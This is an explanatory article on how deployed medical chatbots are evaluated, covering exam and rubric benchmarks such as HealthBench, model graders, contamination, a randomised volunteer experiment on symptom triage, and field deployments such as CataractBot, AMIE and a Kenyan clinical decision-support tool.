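# Evaluating deployed medical chatbots: benchmarks, usage logs and field trials

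## What is being evaluated, and the steps from a question to a health outcome

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Earlier ones followed prewritten scripts. Current ones run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text and produces written answers to written input. Patients ask them about symptoms and test results, carers ask on a relative's behalf, and some health workers use one built into the patient record system. Evaluating a chatbot means finding out whether its answers are good and whether it improves people's health. Good answers do not guarantee better health, so researchers use several methods: fixed sets of test questions, experiments with volunteers, records of real conversations, clinicians' checks of individual answers, and trials in working clinics.

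An LLM writes its answer in small fragments, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Unless its developers connect it to another source, it relies only on patterns learned in training. Most systems choose each fragment partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model can also hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that nothing supports.

### Four kinds of system

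General-purpose chatbots have by far the most users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so the model can compare a new blood test with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But users ask what they like, and early testers had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate area provided for health. An evaluator has to choose whether to test the product for its stated purpose or for the ways people use it.

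Other chatbots serve one hospital and one subject. CataractBot, which runs on WhatsApp at an eye hospital in Bangalore, answers questions from people about to have cataract surgery and from the relatives who look after them. Hospital staff assemble a knowledge base of approved material. For each question, the software retrieves relevant passages and passes them to the LLM, which is instructed to answer only from those passages. If there are none, the patient gets a fixed "I don't know" reply. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely but doesn't prevent them. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who typed only "Reports?" and was told that the surgical team already had the test reports, although the bot had no access to patients' records.

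CataractBot also has an expert in the loop, meaning that a qualified person reviews what the model writes. The patient gets an answer in about nine seconds, marked as unverified, and can act on it before any doctor has seen it. For a medical question, the operating doctor then receives the question, the answer and the patient's basic details, and judges whether the answer is accurate and complete. The patient gets a confirmation if it is; otherwise the doctor types a correction, which the bot merges into a new answer. If the doctor does not respond within three hours, the request also goes to a second doctor. A senior surgeon decides which corrections enter the knowledge base. *CataractBot* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, presents cataract surgery as a low-stakes setting for trying this approach, since the operation is short and usually succeeds.

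Pre-visit interviewers do part of a doctor's work before the appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the main complaint, chose follow-up questions based on a working list of diagnoses, and summarised the patient's account so that the patient could correct it. It then named possible diagnoses for the patient to raise at the visit. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also drafted a management plan, which the researchers scored but did not show to the patient or doctor. A physician watched every conversation over a shared screen, ready to stop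 it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built to catch clinicians' errors. The tool never addresses the patient. When a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far and a summary of the relevant guidelines to an LLM, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow displays a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red, which appears for instance when the notes lack vital signs, displays a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still decides what to do about it.

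Trials take months to run and write up, so evidence from clinics tends to be about models that their makers have since replaced. Penda used GPT-4o and AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by July 2026 OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6.

### From a problem to an outcome

Any of these systems can affect someone's health only through a series of steps. A person with a problem words a question about it, and the system answers. The person interprets the answer and either acts on it or doesn't, which may affect their health. With AI Consult, the user is a clinician. The clinician's notes serve as the question, the coloured alert is the answer, and any effect on the patient's health depends on what the clinician changes in response.

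Suppose a woman at home has a sudden, severe headache. The main worry is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain most often caused by a burst aneurysm. The British NHS's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page tells anyone with a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away to call 999, the emergency number. The right disposition, or recommended next step, is therefore an ambulance. Any one of the steps from her question to her health outcome can go wrong while the rest go well.

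A user may leave an important detail out of her question. For example, she types that she has had a bad headache since lunch and asks whether it could be stress, but doesn't mention that the pain reached full force within a minute or two. The model explains stress headaches, which is a reasonable reply to what she wrote.

A user may also describe all her symptoms and still get a wrong answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers written cases, including one of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and let them consult a chatbot. Two volunteers sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

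A user can misunderstand a correct answer, or understand it and still not act on it safely. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with a headache that the cause could be migraine, tension headache or a bleed, and recommends emergency care if the pain came on suddenly. If she has had migraines before, she might see that word and stop reading. Or she might understand the advice but wait for her husband to come home, or drive herself to hospital, which the NHS advises against.

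The last step, to the health outcome, is the least predictable, because she may die of the bleed even if she does everything right, or go to bed on terrible advice and wake up well. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, says most people with a headache of this kind do not have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, but it still recommends sending every suspected case to an emergency department immediately. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, an article on the warning signs of dangerous headaches, cites a multicentre study that found such a bleed in 6.2% of patients who had the headache and no neurological signs. If a chatbot told a hundred such patients to go to bed, about 94 would have no bleed, though some of them would have another dangerous condition. An evaluation based on the outcomes of its first thirty such users would include only about two bleeds.

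Delay matters too. According to NICE, a brain scan is most accurate within six hours of the first symptom, and the risk of a second bleed is highest in the first day. CataractBot passes an unanswered check to a second doctor after three hours. If a correction took that long to reach her, half of the six-hour period would be gone.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that a Florida man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Ashley Alexander, who runs health products at OpenAI, replied that it is too simple to treat a chatbot as the only influence on a medical decision, and that in the company's evaluations the latest models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time. That figure measures answers to test cases, while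 the lawsuit is about what one man did after getting advice and the harm he says followed. The figure and the allegation could both be accurate. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly health users had an emergency, a 1% failure rate would still mean 3,000 wrong answers a week.

### What each kind of evidence observes

No method in common use covers the whole chain.

| Evidence | What it observes | What it misses |
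|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The answer to a question that the test's designers wrote | How patients word their questions, and everything after the answer |
| Experiment with volunteers | The question, the answer, and the choice a volunteer reports | Real illness, real action and its result |
| Usage log | Real questions and answers, with any follow-up messages | The facts a user left out; action and outcome, unless the user comes back to report them |
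| Clinician verification | A clinician's view of the answer | What the patient understood and did |
| Field trial | Action and outcome, as far as the trial measures them | Where the chain broke, unless researchers also study the conversations |

Clinician verification is weaker than it sounds when a user leaves out important details, because the doctor reads the same message that the model received. If the woman with the headache did not mention how suddenly it came on, the doctor does not know it either and may well approve the reassurance.

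*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the steps from a question to a health outcome into those during the conversation and those after it. Anyone who applies a benchmark score to real use makes assumptions about both. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients' messages are worded like the benchmark's, or that a single message contains all the relevant facts. Researchers can test these by comparing real conversations with the benchmark's. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that people do what the chatbot recommends. Testing these requires data on what people did and what happened to them, which conversations alone cannot provide.

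They define the evaluation–deployment gap as a model's performance in deployment minus its performance on the benchmark, and argue that a better benchmark can close only the part of the gap due to task assumptions. They acknowledge that this part can't be cleanly separated from the rest, since some assumptions need both sorts of data. The gap also needs careful interpretation because the two scores may measure different things. For example, Bean and colleagues found that volunteers with a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone, but this compared people's answers with the model's.

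A playbook from the Center for Global Development, The Agency Fund and IDinsight, three organisations working on development policy and programmes, sets out a similar sequence in four levels: how the model performs, whether the product engages users, whether users change their behaviour, and whether development outcomes improve. The second level covers uptake, which is only an implicit assumption in the chain but matters because an accurate chatbot can't help people who never open it.

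### Proxy outcomes and patient outcomes

A patient outcome is what happens to the patient's health, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death. A proxy outcome is what researchers measure instead, such as the quality of a clinical note. Some drug trials, for example, record blood pressure instead of deaths from heart disease. Researchers use proxies because serious outcomes are rare and slow to appear, so measuring them takes many patients and a long time. But a proxy is reliable only if studies have shown that it changes with the patient outcome.

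The Kenyan study measured both clinicians' errors and patients' recovery. Independent physicians read the notes of visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult, and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment among those who had it. On routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. One explanation is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect. Another is that the errors the tool prevented had little effect on recovery. Part of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care, since AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record and the physicians judged from that record.

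### Statistical terms

Most headaches pass on their own, so the number of chatbot users who recovered is weak evidence that the chatbot helped. Researchers need a comparison group of similar people who don't use the chatbot, and the meaning of the result depends on what that group uses instead. Bean and colleagues let their comparison group use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website, so the study compared chatbots with ordinary searching rather than with no help.

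Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so any differences between the groups in age, education, anxiety or unrecorded traits are also due to chance. Bean and colleagues randomised 1,298 people. The AMIE study had only one group, so its patients' satisfaction cannot show whether they would have been less satisfied without AMIE.

Blinding keeps people from knowing which group they are in, or which group the material they are judging came from, so that their expectations do not affect the result. It is often partial. Bean's volunteers did not know which of three models they had, but the comparison group knew it had none. The AMIE study blinded its evaluators, who scored lists of diagnoses without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

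Many results in this field are reported as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 50 of 100 people in one group name the right condition, their odds are 50 to 50, or 1. If 36 of 100 people in a second group do, their odds are 36 to 64, or about 0.56. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.56, or about 1.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the groups did equally well. Although the odds ratio here is 1.8, only about 1.4 times as many people in the first group named the right condition. The odds ratio and the ratio of proportions are close only when the event is rare.

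A confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. NICE defines it as a range that is likely to include the true value, and a wide one often means that the study was small. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true value. Bean and colleagues reported that the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. When an interval includes 1, the study has not shown a difference, but a real one may still exist. The guide from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, therefore goes too far in allowing readers to conclude that there is no difference between the groups. A small study might produce an interval from 0.5 to 3, which fits a halving of the odds as well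 as a tripling.

Selection bias arises when the people in a study, or in one of its groups, differ systematically from the people they are meant to represent or are compared with. Usage logs always have some, because they include only people who chose to write to the chatbot. Trials introduce it through their entry rules. The AMIE study took only patients whose records listed English as their main language and who had a computer, not just a phone. It excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and it admitted only people whom the clinic's triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care. That last rule protected patients, but it should also have kept out the woman with the sudden headache, so nobody can learn from the study's results how AMIE would have handled her.

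## Benchmarks: exam questions, graded conversations and simulated cases

A benchmark gives a model fixed questions or cases and scores its answers by a fixed rule, with no real user involved. Medical benchmarks began with multiple-choice exams. Newer ones grade free-text replies or let the model work through a simulated case. These are more realistic, but their scores are harder to interpret.

### Exam questions

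MedQA, the best-known exam benchmark, uses questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A question about the headache from the previous section might describe a 45-year-old woman whose pain peaked within a minute and who now has a stiff neck, and list a CT scan of the head among the options for the next step. The model picks an option, a program compares it with the answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. Because no one has to grade written answers, a run costs very little.

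Scores rose quickly. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Med-PaLM, from late 2022, did not perform at an expert level, but its successor reached 86.5% on MedQA in 2023. The company Synduct has since reported 95.4% on licensing questions for its own assistant, DR. INFO.

At that level the questions no longer separate good models from very good ones. In *InclusionMed* (2026), the collaboration of the same name audited 388 candidate benchmarks and reran eight of them on the same eight models. The team called a benchmark saturated if the three best models on it all scored at least 85 out of 100. Three tests of medical knowledge, including a set of exam questions, met that definition, and the team dropped them.

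Exam questions also leave out much of the work. The writer of the headache question had already picked out the relevant details and listed the possible next steps. The woman at home might not mention her neck or how quickly the pain came on.

### HealthBench: conversations and rubrics

OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025 to test replies written in ordinary prose. It has 5,000 conversations, some with laypeople and some with health professionals. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. For every conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging that reply. The 262 physicians who took part had practised in 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

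Each criterion describes one thing a reply might do, and it carries between −10 and +10 points. Helpful behaviour earns points and harmful behaviour loses them. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, who work at Synduct, set out the procedure. A second LLM, the model grader, reads the reply and decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. A program adds up the points for all the criteria met, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive points:

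score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100%. The model's result is the average over all the conversations.

Suppose the woman with the headache writes: "Terrible headache since lunch, it hit me within a minute. Could it be stress?" An invented rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
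|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Explains that such a headache can mean bleeding around the brain | +6 |
| Tells her not to drive herself | +4 |
| Calls stress the likely cause | −8 |

The model replies, "Stress is the most likely cause, but pain this sudden can also come from bleeding around the brain, so call an ambulance now." This reply meets every criterion except the one about driving, so it scores 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 points out of a possible 20, or 40%.

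Suppose another model's reply explains the danger of a bleed, tells her not to drive, doesn't mention stress, and suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow. It earns 6 + 4 = 10 points, or 50%. That is a higher score than the reply that recommended an ambulance, even though waiting until tomorrow could kill her.

The rubric's author can prevent this by adding a penalty for failing to send her to emergency care. With a 10-point penalty, the score for advising her to wait until tomorrow would fall to zero. Some HealthBench rubrics do pair a reward with a penalty in this way. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop, a reply earned 10 points for telling the user to call for help and lost 10 for failing to do so. But in another of their examples, about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen level was falling, DR. INFO's reply scored 50% even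 though it left out the emergency referral that the rubric asked for.

Evaluators also differ on what to do with negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues count any negative score for a reply as zero, so a harmful reply lowers a model's average no more than a useless one. For a later version of the benchmark, *InclusionMed* kept negative scores for single replies and applied the zero floor only to the final average, so a harmful reply can lower the result more than a useless one.

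OpenAI reports results for the full set and for two subsets. The Consensus subset uses only 34 criteria, each validated by at least two physicians. The Hard subset contains 1,000 conversations chosen because leading models did badly on them.

| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

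GPT-4o scores nearly 89% on one HealthBench subset and zero on another. A developer could truthfully advertise either figure, so readers can't interpret a HealthBench score unless they know which subset it comes from.

### How far to trust a model grader

A rubric breaks one hard judgement into many smaller ones, which should make grading easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that when OpenAI compared its original grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians, the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

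MedHELM, a benchmark of 121 clinical tasks, uses a jury of several LLMs to score answers. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) gives the jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians as 0.47, against 0.43 between clinicians. A value of 1 means that raters give the same answer identical scores, and values near 0 mean that they hardly agree. The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, but this is a lower standard than it sounds because two clinicians often disagreed.

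Averaging over thousands of replies cancels out random disagreements, but not a consistent bias. Length may be one source of bias, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The grader may also score some models' writing higher than others'. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a medical system they had built on Google's Gemini models. It scored 62.7% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the grading and 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Gemini may give higher scores to text from its own model family, although results for one system can't establish this. Whatever the cause, a difference of three points is large enough to reorder the leading models.

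Scores also depend on the software that runs the test. In 115 of the 525 conversations that Cruz and Rey-Blanco used, the user asks a follow-up question, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. The standard software passed on only the last message, so the system had to produce a table without knowing the subject. When they passed on the whole conversation, the same system's average score rose by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with another.

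### Current scores

Those 525 conversations make up HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in spring 2026. OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a chatbot, including some in which they tried to make the model fail. The scoring corrects for length. Because the users are physicians, a high score is only indirect evidence of how well a model advises patients.

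GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% at the launch, and OpenAI's specialised product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 63.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra model, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI, which has an interest in the results, made the benchmark, supplies the grader and itself ran the tests of Claude.

Physicians who wrote their own replies scored 43.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that they had unlimited time and access to the web. Their score is probably low because the rubrics reward thoroughness, not because they gave bad advice more than half the time. A busy clinician's short answer may be adequate without being thorough. A model that beats the physicians' score therefore satisfies the rubrics better, but doesn't necessarily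 give safer advice.

An average also hides large differences between tasks. *InclusionMed* broke down the HealthBench Professional results of the top ten models in its overall ranking. Their median score was 69.1 for communication with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculations. Individual models' scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Some of these task groups are small. Only 32 of the 1,034 tasks in the project's whole collection mainly test communication with patients.

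The team also sorted the rubric criteria by what they assess. The ten models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, earning a median of 66.1% of the available weight. A chatbot with this skill would ask the woman with the headache how quickly the pain came on.

InclusionMed excluded the original HealthBench from its index because scores in the audit differed so little across the eight models, which ranged from GPT-6 Astra to a small open model. That left the index with no benchmark mainly about helping patients or the public, even though many patients use these systems.

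Combined rankings depend heavily on which tests they include and how they weight them. InclusionMed's index puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 49.1 points, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.9. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58. Only 35% of that index's weight goes to tests labelled as health-related, and the rest goes to skills such as office work and reasoning over long documents. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would learn little from either ranking.

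### Tests of ChatGPT's health advice

OpenAI has also had physicians rate ChatGPT's replies directly. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations. They had no time limit and could use the internet but not AI. A separate panel compared these with replies from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above both the physicians and the older models on every criterion. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when needed.

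Evaluators need cases with an agreed disposition to measure how often a chatbot misjudges urgency, because preferences between replies don't show this. They have to count two kinds of error. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, as when a chatbot tells someone with a brain bleed to see a doctor tomorrow. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending someone with an ordinary headache to an emergency department.

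OpenAI's 99% figure for emergency referrals, mentioned in the previous section, measures only under-triage. A chatbot that told everyone to call an ambulance would score 100% on that measure and be useless. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know the over-triage rate from the same test and how obvious the emergencies were, since a brain bleed in someone who often has migraines is much harder to recognise than crushing chest pain.

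### Simulated cases

An exam question provides all the facts needed to answer it. Doctors usually have to find the facts by asking questions and ordering tests, and they may settle on a diagnosis too early. A single-turn question can't test for that error, which is one reason researchers now build cases that reveal information step by step.

Microsoft used simulated cases to test MAI-DxO, its diagnostic system, in a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The system and generalist physicians each worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. It also reports that on more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

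The result on emergency cases matters more for ordinary care, because journals publish unusual cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. The physicians did better on typical cases, but MAI-DxO still led by 33 points. This is strong evidence that the system can choose what to ask as well as interpret the answers. The result is weaker evidence about a chatbot on someone's phone, since a person at home can't order a scan and may answer questions wrongly or not at all.

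*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated cases to test models in a different role, as a doctor's assistant. Its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, is built from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records. In each of its 324 sessions, a doctor makes four requests, and the model can look things up in the record or question a simulated patient. The researchers prepared the patient's answers in advance from the same hospital stay, so every model gets the same answers. The doctor's wording gets vaguer as the session goes on. A late request may begin "given all this", and the model has to infer what "this" covers.

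A model grader checks each reply against several criteria, and the reply's score is the share of criteria it meets. The strictest measure counts a session as a success only if all four replies reach a set threshold. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on 90% of replies, with its errors falling at random, would succeed in only about 66% of sessions (0.9⁴). Du and colleagues conclude that leading models are not yet reliable assistants.

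PhysicianBench, which InclusionMed included in its index, tests models on tasks in a simulated record system and checks 670 steps across 100 cases. Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 9% of the steps but completed only 62 of the cases, because a case counts as complete only if every step in it is right.

### Questions from health workers in Rwanda

Most of these benchmarks come from rich countries. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, built one from questions recorded by 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. These workers have narrow training and are often the first people a patient sees. Each received a phone and a day's instruction in describing a case, covering symptoms, background, their own assessment and what they had done. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda.

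Nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534 that had poor sound, did not follow the format, or lacked the information a clinician would need to answer. Linguists corrected the transcripts and translations of the remaining 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers, as did five LLMs.

Six senior doctors rated the answers to a random sample of questions on 11 scales from 1 to 5, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians on every scale, and Gemini-2 averaged 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. When the researchers asked the models questions in Kinyarwanda instead of English, four models' scores fell by about 0.15 points and the fifth model, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. A model's answer in English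 cost about a third of a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's.

The clinicians' answers scored well on avoiding irrelevant material but badly on including important information. Rutunda and colleagues think this is because the clinicians wrote briefly, and that the raters preferred the models' longer, more structured answers. A health worker treating a sick child might prefer a short, correct answer. It's unclear how much of the 0.83-point difference would remain if the clinicians and models had written at the same length.

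The questions are realistic in subject and language, but more complete than many that a live service would receive. The workers had learned to include the information an expert would need, and the nurses removed questions that still lacked it. A deployed model would receive incomplete questions and have to detect what was missing. The benchmark also allows only one question and one answer, so a model gets no credit for asking for missing information.

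### What benchmarks do well

Even so, no other method can compare so many systems so quickly. InclusionMed ran 22 models on HealthBench Professional, eight times on each case, for 4,200 graded replies per model. A clinical trial with 22 arms would need a very large number of patients. A developer can also run a benchmark on a new model before anyone uses it, and anyone with access to the questions and the grader can repeat the test.

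Benchmarks are also the safest way to study rare emergencies. A small field study would include only a few brain bleeds, but a benchmark can contain three hundred, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Researchers can also see whether the advice changes when they alter one detail, such as how fast the pain came on, and keep everything else constant, which they can't do with real patients.

A bad result is therefore very useful, and easier to interpret than a good one. If a model misses clearly described emergencies on a benchmark, there is no good reason to expect it to do better when a frightened person describes them badly.

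### Contamination, tidy inputs and disputed answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, so its score partly measures memory. Public exam questions are an obvious risk, as are published case reports. InclusionMed made a private test from 312 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed wording that gave away the diagnosis. But the original articles are still available and may well be in a model's training data.

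Developers can also fit a system to a test without any leak. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that earlier versions of their system had lost points on HealthBench Professional mostly because they lacked specialist knowledge. They added more of it, starting with the specialties where the system had most to gain, and tested it again on the same benchmark. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the final score of 62.7% probably overstates how well the system would do on new cases. Cases that no developer has seen would give a fairer figure.

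Another weakness is that benchmark cases are usually complete and well written. Laban and colleagues (2025), cited by Du and colleagues, found that performance fell by an average of 39% when tasks were revealed bit by bit over a conversation instead of stated in full in one message. Only 79 of the 388 benchmarks that InclusionMed collected involve more than one round of conversation. Even conversational benchmarks leave out the person who has to understand the advice, which helps explain why high scores have predicted little about how well volunteers do with the same models.

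Finally, someone has to decide what counts as the right answer. In Rwanda, pairs of doctors first rated answers separately, then met to discuss any scores more than one point apart. If they could not settle a disagreement, the researchers dropped the question, which happened 18 times. This makes the remaining scores more consistent, but it may remove the questions on which good doctors differ, where a chatbot's advice is hardest to judge. The right answer can also depend on local conditions. Recommending an immediate CT scan is right in Boston, but in a village hours from the nearest scanner, a correct answer also has to include how to get the patient there.

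### Real patient data

Until recently, very few evaluations used data from actual care. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 systematic review of 519 studies, of which only 5% did. That review was too early to cover most of the work described here. HealthBench Professional starts from real conversations with clinicians, and PhysAssistBench starts from real hospital records.

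Unell and colleagues studied an LLM inside the record system of an academic medical centre. They collected 74,729 interactions over about seven months, of which clinicians had rated 1,196 (1.6%) with a thumbs up or down. Residents used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more often, so the ratings do not represent all users equally. A thumbs down can also mean that a correct answer was in the wrong style. Usage data contains real questions instead of a benchmark's artificial ones, but it usually lacks reference answers for grading the responses.

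The newer benchmarks also draw their cases from a narrow range of countries. InclusionMed could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its index, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Only 104 of the 388 benchmarks it considered came with enough material for other researchers to rerun them directly.

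## Experiments in which volunteers use a chatbot on written cases

Benchmarks leave out the user, so they can't show whether an ordinary person would get good advice from a model that is capable of giving it. Researchers can test this by giving volunteers a written description of an illness, letting them consult a chatbot, and asking what they would do. Bad advice harms nobody in such an experiment, and doctors can agree on the right answers in advance. The main example is the study by Bean and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026.

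### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten cases, including a common cold, pneumonia, a pulmonary embolism and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. In the haemorrhage case, the volunteer plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Every case describes the person's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and includes irrelevant details, so the volunteer has to work out what to tell the chatbot.

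The three doctors revised each case until they all agreed on which of five dispositions was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each case. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four named it.

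Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and paid them £2.25 each. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most volunteers worked through two cases, and the researchers collected data until each group had produced 600 responses.

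Volunteers answered two questions about each case. One asked which of the five services they needed, and only the doctors' choice counted as correct. Choosing the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance therefore scored no better than choosing to stay at home. The other question asked for all the medical conditions relevant to that decision. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and the scoring software allowed for misspellings.

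### Results with and without a user

To test the models without a user, the researchers gave each model the full text of every case 60 times and asked it the same two questions. They added this test after preregistering the volunteer experiment, so the plan they published before collecting data did not cover it.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
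| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Volunteers using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while the people using them did so in about a third. The comparison group did better than the chatbot users, with an odds ratio of 1.76. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, a little under half of the comparison group did. The comparison group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions the doctors had marked as red flags.

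The large drop, from 95% to about 34%, applies only to naming conditions. For dispositions, chatbot users and the comparison group did about equally well, and most people in every group chose wrongly, usually by underestimating the urgency. The models weren't good at this task either. Llama 3 alone was right less than half the time, and its lead over the volunteers who used it was small enough to be due to chance.

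Naming a condition is an odd test of whether someone is safe. If the woman with the sudden headache calls an ambulance without having heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, she has done what she needed to do, but she would score zero on this measure. The score also depends on list length. One match was enough, so a model that listed five conditions had more chances than a volunteer, and volunteers listed 1.33 on average. Some of the drop from 95% may therefore come from people writing shorter lists. List length matters less when chatbot users are compared with the comparison group, since both typed their answers into the same form.

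The volunteers were also acting out the cases. They read about a headache instead of having one, and if the chatbot asked about something the case did not mention, they had no true answer to give. A real patient could answer and would have more reason to keep going. But doctors had already described the volunteers' symptoms in clear English, while someone in pain at home has to find the words herself. Real patients might therefore do better or worse than the volunteers, and the experiment can't show which, so 34% is not a reliable estimate of their success rate. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the volunteers in every group were acting.

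Volunteers who used GPT-4o did worse than the comparison group at naming conditions and no better at choosing where to go for care. After the task, however, they were more willing than the comparison group to recommend LLMs to family and friends for medical purposes, so a developer who relied on users' opinions would have concluded that the chatbot had helped.

### Where the right answers were lost

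The researchers checked the saved conversations for relevant conditions. At least one came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. In roughly a third of conversations, the model did not mention a relevant condition, though it almost certainly would have if given the whole case. Volunteers' final answers contained a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did.

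Incomplete messages explain some of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the volunteer's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the volunteer mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One volunteer given the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

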